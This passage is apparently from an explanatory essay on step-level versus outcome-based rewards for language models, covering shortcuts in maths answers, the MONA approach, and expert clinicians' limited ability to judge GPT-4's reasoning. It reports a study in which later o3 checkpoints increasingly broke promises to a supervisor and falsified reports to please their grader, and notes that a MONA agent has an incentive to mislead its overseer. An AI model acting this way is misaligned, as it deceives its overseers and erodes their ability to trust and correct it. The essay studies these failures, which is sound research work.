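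Scoring each step for correctness might not help much against shortcuts, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be free of errors. A step checker tried by Ren and colleagues flagged 85% of the solutions that used shortcuts, but also 53% of those that didn't. Detecting a shortcut requires judging whether the method suits the problem, which is closer to the overseer's job in MONA.

Forbidding shortcuts lowered accuracy. The strictest of four prompts required three models to commit to a method in advance and to abstain if they couldn't derive the answer. Shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers that the models hadn't properly derived. Whether losing those answers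 matters depends on the user, since someone who only needs the six primes has no reason to care how the model found them.

### Models that side with their grader

A shortcut in a mathematics problem is usually harmless. Training on a grader's scores could cause a more serious problem by teaching a model to pursue high scores more than what its developers want. These two goals are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

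*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

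Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was quite honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have been reassuring. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying reports and in harmless choices of coding style. Over four saved versions, the models increasingly followed what they believed the grader preferred over what users or leadership preferred, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

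Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause. They checked other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found them inadequate. But the evidence comes mostly from one training run, and no comparison run used step rewards.

The experiment supports Ought's worry about optimizing for a score more than it supports Ought's remedy. A model that has learned to please its grader could also learn to please one that grades each step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about its current step. MONA removes only the incentive to prepare for rewards at later steps.

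### The limits of the overseer

The main objection to rewarding a model's written reasoning is that the model may not have used that reasoning to produce its answer. Rewarding how the reasoning reads may also make it less informative.

Even when the written steps are genuine, overseers may not be able to judge them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to answer 319 multiple-choice medical questions and evaluate GPT-4's reasoning on each. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but matched the answer key only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time.

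The clinicians also agreed with GPT-4's answer more than half the time. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model did badly on these questions. For one clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and matches with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The others, who divided the same questions between them, hardly changed. A plausible argument may therefore sway even an expert who has the chance to check it.

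These results probably understate how well clinicians judge ordinary medical advice. Choosing questions that GPT-4 got wrong also favors questions with a wrong answer key. Neither clinician matched the key on 97 of the chosen questions, and some of those disagreements may reflect differences between British and American practice.

Another part of *FindTheFlaws* is closer to step scoring because reviewers judged arguments sentence by sentence. In surgery, two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences, and at least one found a problem in 1,077. In 479 of those, or 44%, the other doctor saw nothing wrong. In evidence law, 58 of 254 sentences drew an objection from exactly one of three attorneys.

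Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. With the surgical arguments, two doctors often disagreed even about a single sentence.
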